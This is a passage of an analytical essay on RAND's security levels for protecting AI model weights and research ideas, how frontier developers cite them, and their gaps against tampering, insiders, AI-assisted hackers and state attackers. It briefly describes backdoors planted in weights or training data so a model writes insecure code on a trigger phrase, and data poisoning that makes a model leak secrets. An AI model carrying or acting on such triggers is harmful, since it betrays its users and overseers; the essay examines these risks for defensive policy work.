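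Companies have also influenced lawmakers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation draws on the frameworks, and Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A developer that puts SL4 in its framework might therefore hope to see it in a future law. Anthropic says its recommendations guide its public policy work, so in its case this motive is hard to separate from wanting competitors to meet the same level.

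**Imitation** should spread the levels once a leading company uses them, and Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But Meta, OpenAI and xAI published new frameworks between April and June 2026, after Google and Anthropic had named RAND levels, and none of the three used the levels. Four months may be too short for Anthropic's example to have had much effect, but Google's had been public for more than a year.

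**Shared contacts** are a better explanation. RAND thanks Holden Karnofsky for contributing to the editing, review or strategy of its 2024 report. According to Williams and Freund, he later led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the first to name SL4. Someone who had worked on RAND's report would naturally think of its levels when he needed a short name for security against states. Williams and Freund also say that he considers standards such as SL5 impossible at present, which may be why Anthropic's recommendations stop at SL4. But contact alone does not lead to adoption, since OpenAI names no RAND level even though its security chief contributed to the draft standard for SL5.

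### A cheap sign of seriousness

A less flattering explanation is that citing RAND is an easy way to make a framework look rigorous. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, also sociologists, argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt respected formal practices to gain legitimacy while their daily work changes little. If that is happening here, we would expect developers to cite the scale but keep its measures optional and avoid outside checks.

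The record matches all three predictions. Google treats RAND's measures as optional, Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 on its own, and neither appears to have published an outside confirmation of its level. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also cites a study of how well AI companies had kept various voluntary commitments, which found that they did worst on securing model weights. But companies keep much of their security secret, so a poor score may partly reflect what they chose not to publish.

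Meta, Amazon and OpenAI did not cite RAND's levels, so a citation probably has more drawbacks or fewer benefits than this explanation implies. One reason may be that a named level invites precise criticism. Google had written "SL2" beside its weapons threshold, so Sella Nevo of RAND could point out exactly which attackers that level would not stop. To criticise Amazon's list of controls in the same way, he would first have had to work out what the controls would achieve. Another reason may be that large developers already have certificates their customers recognise, so a mention of RAND would add little.

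The explanation that developers wanted RAND's prestige works best for Magic and Microsoft, which cite RAND's report without choosing a level. It works less well for Google, which assigned different levels to different thresholds and later raised three of them, neither of which it needed to do if it only wanted prestige.

### Explanations that make the same predictions

The evidence best supports the explanation that developers chose RAND's scale because they had no other suitable one, and named its levels because they wanted to address the whole industry. Pressure from regulators and imitation have the least support. The evidence can't settle how far the two companies are sincerely asking others to match a level and how far they are seeking easy credit, because either motive would produce a text that sets a demanding level for the industry without obliging a company to reach it alone. Shared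 contacts could have made the scale familiar whichever motive was stronger.

Sacrifices would help distinguish developers that sincerely want everyone to reach SL4 from those that only want easy credit. A sincere developer could, for example, publish its own audited security level or lobby to make SL4 a legal minimum. Anthropic made a real sacrifice when it delayed training its next model, partly to improve the security of its weights. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic takes theft seriously, but it doesn't explain why the company cites RAND.

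OpenAI's next framework could be a better test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The 2025 version mostly didn't specify how OpenAI would respond to those thresholds, so the company now has to decide how strong its security should be. If it names a RAND level only in advice to the whole industry, that would support the explanation that developers use the scale to address each other. If it commits to meeting a level itself, whatever its competitors do, the fit between RAND's levels and capability thresholds would look more important than it does now.

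## Objections to RAND's levels as a reference standard

The most serious objections to RAND's scale are that it covers only the theft of weights, and that its estimates of what attackers can do predate the AI agents attackers used in 2026. RAND has since built a second scale that covers research ideas, which answers part of the first objection. The original scale's estimates for state attackers were uncertain from the start, and RAND considers SL5 unachievable without further development and probably government help.

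### What a scale for theft leaves out

RAND limited its 2024 report to the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It left out tampering and sabotage, the security of training data and source code, misuse by people with legitimate access, and what to do after a theft, though it called all of these important.

RAND's levels leave out tampering, which is a serious omission. A saboteur could alter the weights or the training data so that a model works normally until it sees a certain phrase, then writes insecure code. Some of RAND's SL3 measures would help, such as requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code and regularly comparing systems with a trusted configuration. The limits on outgoing data would not help, because they rely on a thief having to move a huge file out, while a saboteur may only need to make a small change.

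Companies also have less reason to guard against tampering than against theft. In his SL5 proposal, published by IFP, Sella Nevo points out that a backdoor planted by a foreign power for use in wartime would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime. His proposal therefore covers malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft.

Google's framework calls for security against the "exfiltration or unauthorized modification" of weights, but RAND defined the levels it recommends only for theft. A developer could meet SL4 as RAND describes it and still lack the protection against tampering that Google wants.

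Misuse by customers is less of a problem for the scale, because safety frameworks address it through filters and other product protections. But neither those protections nor RAND's levels fully cover an intruder who uses a model without copying it. A spy who took over an employee's account could run the company's best model on its own computers, without the filters that customers face. The spy would only need to get text out, and even the 1 gigabyte a month that RAND suggests as a researcher's quota at SL3 has room for well over 100 million words.

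An employee could misuse a model without breaking in. Google says its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough to deal with insider misuse at its current misuse thresholds. That is a confident claim, because these models could help someone kill large numbers of people, and an employee would need only a series of conversations to get that help.

RAND can reply that theft is a clear enough problem to grade, whereas a single grade for theft, tampering and misuse would hide which of them a company had neglected. This is a good reason to have separate scales, but it doesn't justify treating a grade for protection against theft as a grade for all of a company's AI security.

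The gap matters most for automated AI research, and Google concedes that RAND did not design its scale for that case. Google expects research to speed up through models working with a company's tools and procedures. A competitor might then gain as much from learning how the company trains its models as from stealing one.

### A second scale for research ideas

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), extends the scale to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. To avoid confusion, it calls the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, with W for weights.

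Such ideas are valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. That is almost a threefold gain in efficiency each year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8), so a rival that stole a year's improvements could get the same results with roughly a third of the computing power.

A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. Stolen weights are only one model, but the thief can use them immediately. A small criminal group would have little use for the method, though it could sell it to someone with those resources.

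Ideas are harder to guard for several reasons:

- **They are small.** Participants in the study thought that the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.
- **They are everywhere.** A company can keep weights on a few servers, but its ideas are in code, documents, messages, slides and people's heads.
- **Many people need them.** Engineers can work with a model without reading its weights, but they often can't apply a method without knowing it.
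- **Some are visible from outside.** A competitor may be able to infer part of a model's design from its answers or its speed.

Limits on outgoing data, which work well for weights, are therefore almost useless for ideas. The 2026 list of attack vectors reflects this. It has 44 entries, compared with 38 for weights, and far more of them involve people, surveillance or physical access.

| Kind of attack | Vectors for weights (2024) | Vectors for ideas (2026) |
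|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code, using stolen credentials, or defeating or bypassing access controls | 15 | 10 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| Surveillance and other indirect access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| **Total** | **38** | **44** |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six of the 44 as new and specific to ideas: former employees, drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, and poisoning training data so that a model gives secrets away. The other 38 do not exactly match the old list. They leave out model distillation, for example, and add seduction.

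The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. The table shows how it changes with each level and gives examples of other measures that would affect employees.

| Level | How the company divides its knowledge | Other effects on employees |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No division specified | Very few |
| ISL2 | Only teams that need sensitive research receive it | Security training and restrictions on browser extensions |
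| ISL3 | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people | No personal devices for AI research; clear desks; spot checks |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Remote work only from approved places; strict rules on foreign travel; a duty to report relationships |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | No remote work on protected ideas; travel restrictions; living quarters on site |

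A company can choose different levels for its weights and its ideas, such as WSL4 and ISL2. That could be reasonable if the main danger is that someone will steal the model and use it as it is. It makes less sense for a company that has automated AI research, because a foreign state that failed to steal the model could still learn how to build one. Google's framework recommends SL4 for the weights of a model that can automate AI research but assigns no level to the methods behind it.

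The new scale only partly answers the objection about scope. It covers theft and leaks, and touches on tampering only where it affects secrecy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also let each organisation decide which ideas to protect. This is sensible, because publishing a method can help medicine or safety research, but it means a company could claim ISL4 after classifying very little as sensitive.

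### Criminals and insiders in one class

RAND's OC3 class covers both a gang of hackers and a disgruntled researcher, who require different defences. Fast software updates help against the gang, while screening staff and restricting what they can copy help against the researcher. A company strong against only one of them would fall short of SL3, and an outsider could not tell from the label which one it was strong against.

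RAND acknowledges this variety, but says that defending against either threat costs a similar amount, and combines the measures for both in its SL3 benchmark. The defences also overlap. A hacker who takes over an employee's account can do whatever the employee can, so restrictions on employees stop many outsiders too.

This is a good defence of SL3 as a plan for a security team, but the grouping is a bigger problem for the scores. Each OC3 score describes whichever attacker in the class is best at that method, so the OC3 column combines the gang's hacking skills with the researcher's access, and few real attackers have both. A company that wanted to know its risk from the gang or the researcher alone would have to make its own estimates.

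Developers have also split the attacker class in practice, as Anthropic did when it excluded some insiders from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop. If companies reported separate grades for outsiders and insiders, such exclusions would be much easier to see, and RAND would not have to change its list of measures.

A single ranking of attackers also doesn't account for where the company is. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. It warns that companies will find security much harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. RAND's low score for military takeover, for example, depends on governments fearing retaliation, but a government that seizes a data centre on its own soil has little reason to fear it. A company in such a country could have every SL4 measure and still be unable to keep its weights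 from its own government.

### Uncertain estimates for states

RAND's experts agreed least about OC4 and OC5, the two attacker classes that matter most for the most dangerous models. RAND reports that some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every class, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

If the first group is right, Google and Anthropic are recommending needless expense when they call for SL4. If the second is right, even a developer that reached SL5 would have false confidence in its security. RAND's levels are a compromise between these views, and no published test shows which view is closer to the truth.

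The experts also disagreed about which measures are most effective. Some called limits on outgoing data incredibly useful and easy to combine with normal research. Others said they don't work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. This is a practical problem for a company that can afford only half the SL4 measures this year, because it can't tell from the list which to adopt first.

Some of the disagreement may come from the experts' backgrounds. In the 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some people from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals, while most people from intelligence considered them essential. Former intelligence staff may know about operations that others have never heard of, but they may also overestimate a threat they spent their careers on, so the result depends partly on which experts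 RAND invites.

The later study leaves the matter unsettled because its evidence is no stronger. It drew on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in person in May 2025. The experts judged whether each attack was feasible, yes or no, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means the experts broadly agreed that an attack is feasible, not that it is likely to succeed.

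RAND's best reply is that better public evidence hardly exists, since states tend to keep their operations secret. This secrecy is one reason RAND's scores may be too low, and RAND gives another. People often judge an attack by what the tools would cost to buy or develop, but a state that already has the tools can reuse them for much less.

That is a convincing argument for caution, but it doesn't show how far off the scores are. RAND could make the uncertainty clearer by publishing the range of answers next to each score. If intelligence agencies regularly staged attacks on AI companies, as Nevo proposes, they would also produce a record of how often such attacks succeed against known defences, which the interviews cannot provide.

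### Weak attackers with AI agents

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some of them could change substantially. The 2026 report on ideas keeps the five attacker classes, with the same numbers of people and budgets, although one person can now direct many AI agents.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), its account of recent attacks that used such agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports its main findings. AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers were using software designed for testing defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from failures at once and cost little to run.

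But the NCSC also found that the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though future tools might be stealthier.

A weak group with such tools belongs in a higher class if the tools make its operations as capable as that class's. One person with AI agents would count as OC3 if the resulting operation were as capable as one run by ten experienced professionals. The table shows what separates the classes. Its last column is an inference from the NCSC's findings and RAND's definitions.

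| Step | What the stronger class has | Could AI agents supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 to OC2 | Broad security skills, weeks of work and some hacking infrastructure | Largely |
| OC2 to OC3 | Ten professionals, months of work and major infrastructure, or an insider's access | Much of the labour, but not the access |
| OC3 to OC4 | Spies, legal cover, intercepted communications and a steady supply of unknown software flaws | Mostly not, except perhaps the flaws |
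| OC4 to OC5 | Secret expertise and access built up over decades | Mostly not |

AI agents can plausibly give an amateur or a lone professional some of the hacking ability of an OC3 group. But they can't give a criminal group some of the abilities that make a state dangerous, such as placing a spy in the company or tapping its communications.

The November findings don't show that many amateurs have made this jump. RAND noted in 2024 that ready-made toolkits already let people with extremely limited expertise search systems for known flaws, so part of the change is an improvement on an existing capability. Competent hackers may also gain more than complete beginners. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, linked the growing risk to the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

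Cheaper attacks increase the risk even if no attacker moves up a class, because attackers can afford more attempts. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, going from ten independent attempts to fifty raises the chance of at least one success from about 40 percent to 92 percent. This calculation overstates the danger when the same tool is used repeatedly against the same defence, because those attempts aren't independent. But a method that RAND scored 1 could still become a serious threat through repetition alone.

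A week after its November findings, the NCSC published a more alarming post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI evaluator. The institute had not planted a flaw, which suggests that the models had to find one themselves.

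This affects the boundary between criminals and states, because a steady supply of unknown flaws is one of the few state advantages that depends purely on software skill. If criminals can soon use AI to find such flaws at scale, RAND's OC3 score for that method will be the first that needs to rise. A laboratory test doesn't show that criminals can do this yet, and the attacks the NCSC described in November relied on familiar weaknesses.

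Some of RAND's recommended measures have become outdated faster than its attacker classes. KBY Technologies says the NCSC now wants organisations to install updates within hours, whereas the SL3 benchmark allows days even for critical ones. The number of updates has also grown. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive as saying that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

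This makes Google's choice to use RAND's goals rather than its measures look better, although a company still needs an up-to-date list of measures to know whether it is meeting the goal.

The ranking itself is still useful because states have many advantages that AI does not provide. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also predicts that AI will change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than their aims. RAND should redo its scores for ordinary hacking by OC1 to OC3. Companies at SL2 should be the most worried about the result, because their defences assume that a lone professional can't work like a team, and AI agents weaken that assumption most.

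### Whether any company can stop a leading state

RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. But it excluded from the SL5 benchmark any solution that needed novel research or might prove infeasible. RAND therefore considers SL5 a very large engineering project, for which companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

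Pessimists can point to the breaches RAND lists at several American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, American nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. To illustrate attackers' resources, RAND also reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone, and that the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

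These cases show that no defender should feel safe, but they don't prove that SL5 is impossible. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many attacks failed. Many of the victims were also protecting things that are easier to steal than weights. A spy can memorize a secret document, but a stolen model is useless without most of a very large file.

The phrase "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" makes the dispute harder to settle because it leaves open how often SL5 should work. Suppose three states each run one top-priority operation against a company during the two years in which its model is most valuable. If each operation has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one steals the weights is 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). To keep that chance below 20 percent, each operation would need about a 93 percent chance of failing. Someone could reasonably believe SL5 would stop most such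 operations and still expect the weights to be stolen.

Whether SL5 is achievable depends largely on how people use the model. A company could plausibly keep a model's weights safe in an isolated building with few visitors. Protecting a model that answers millions of customers is much harder, and RAND thinks it would take new kinds of hardware. Nevo's proposal allows for this by starting with small government sites that could serve as "emergency" refuges for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. SL5 looks ambitious but possible for a model with a few hundred approved users, though the pessimists currently have the better case for a popular commercial product.

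If these critics are right, companies and governments should also plan for what happens after a theft, which RAND left out of its report. Strong security would still be useful, because defences that a leading state could beat only with one of its few top-priority operations would stop nearly everyone else and could delay the state by months.

### What SL4 and SL5 would cost in research speed

RAND says SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below it, but does not estimate how much it would slow research. The experts' estimates varied widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for ideas than for weights, because protecting ideas restricts conversations, documents and travel as well as access to a file.

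At ISL4, for example, a company would ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. A frontier developer could run its own assistant internally, so it would lose less than a smaller firm. ISL5's rule that nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments could do more damage. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, but the rule might allow someone who understood both the training data and the model's design to work on only one of them.

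A rough calculation shows why companies hesitate to adopt SL4. Suppose it slowed a company's research by 20 percent, a loss of 2.4 months of progress over a year. If the company is three months ahead of its closest rival and a theft would wipe out that lead, SL4 is worth the delay to the company only if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 80 percentage points. With a one-year lead, a cut of 20 points would be enough. Companies with the smallest leads therefore have the weakest self-interested reason to adopt SL4.

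The calculation counts only the company's position in the race and leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else, which is the main reason for SL4. The result also changes if all the leading companies slow down together, because none of them loses ground to the others. This supports Google's view that the whole field must adopt SL4, although a foreign competitor outside the arrangement would still gain ground.

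The burden may also be lighter than it first appears. RAND thinks that better interfaces, which let people use weights without copying them, can ease much of the conflict over who has access. AI agents could help too, because they can work inside an isolated network without the inconveniences people face there, such as leaving their phones at the door. But the agents would then need broad access to the company's secrets, and security staff at frontier developers already worry that internal AI tools will show employees information from compartments they aren't allowed to enter.

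Nevo responds to the cost of SL5 by proposing to prepare for it without adopting it yet. In the version IFP published, he argues that developing the necessary tools does not in itself slow AI progress. This is largely true of new chips and experimental buildings, which specialists can work on while everyone else carries on. It is less true of changes to how a company works, such as vetting staff, separating suppliers and dividing research into compartments. Each of these can take years, and a company that postpones all three could have a secure building long before it has staff who can use it.
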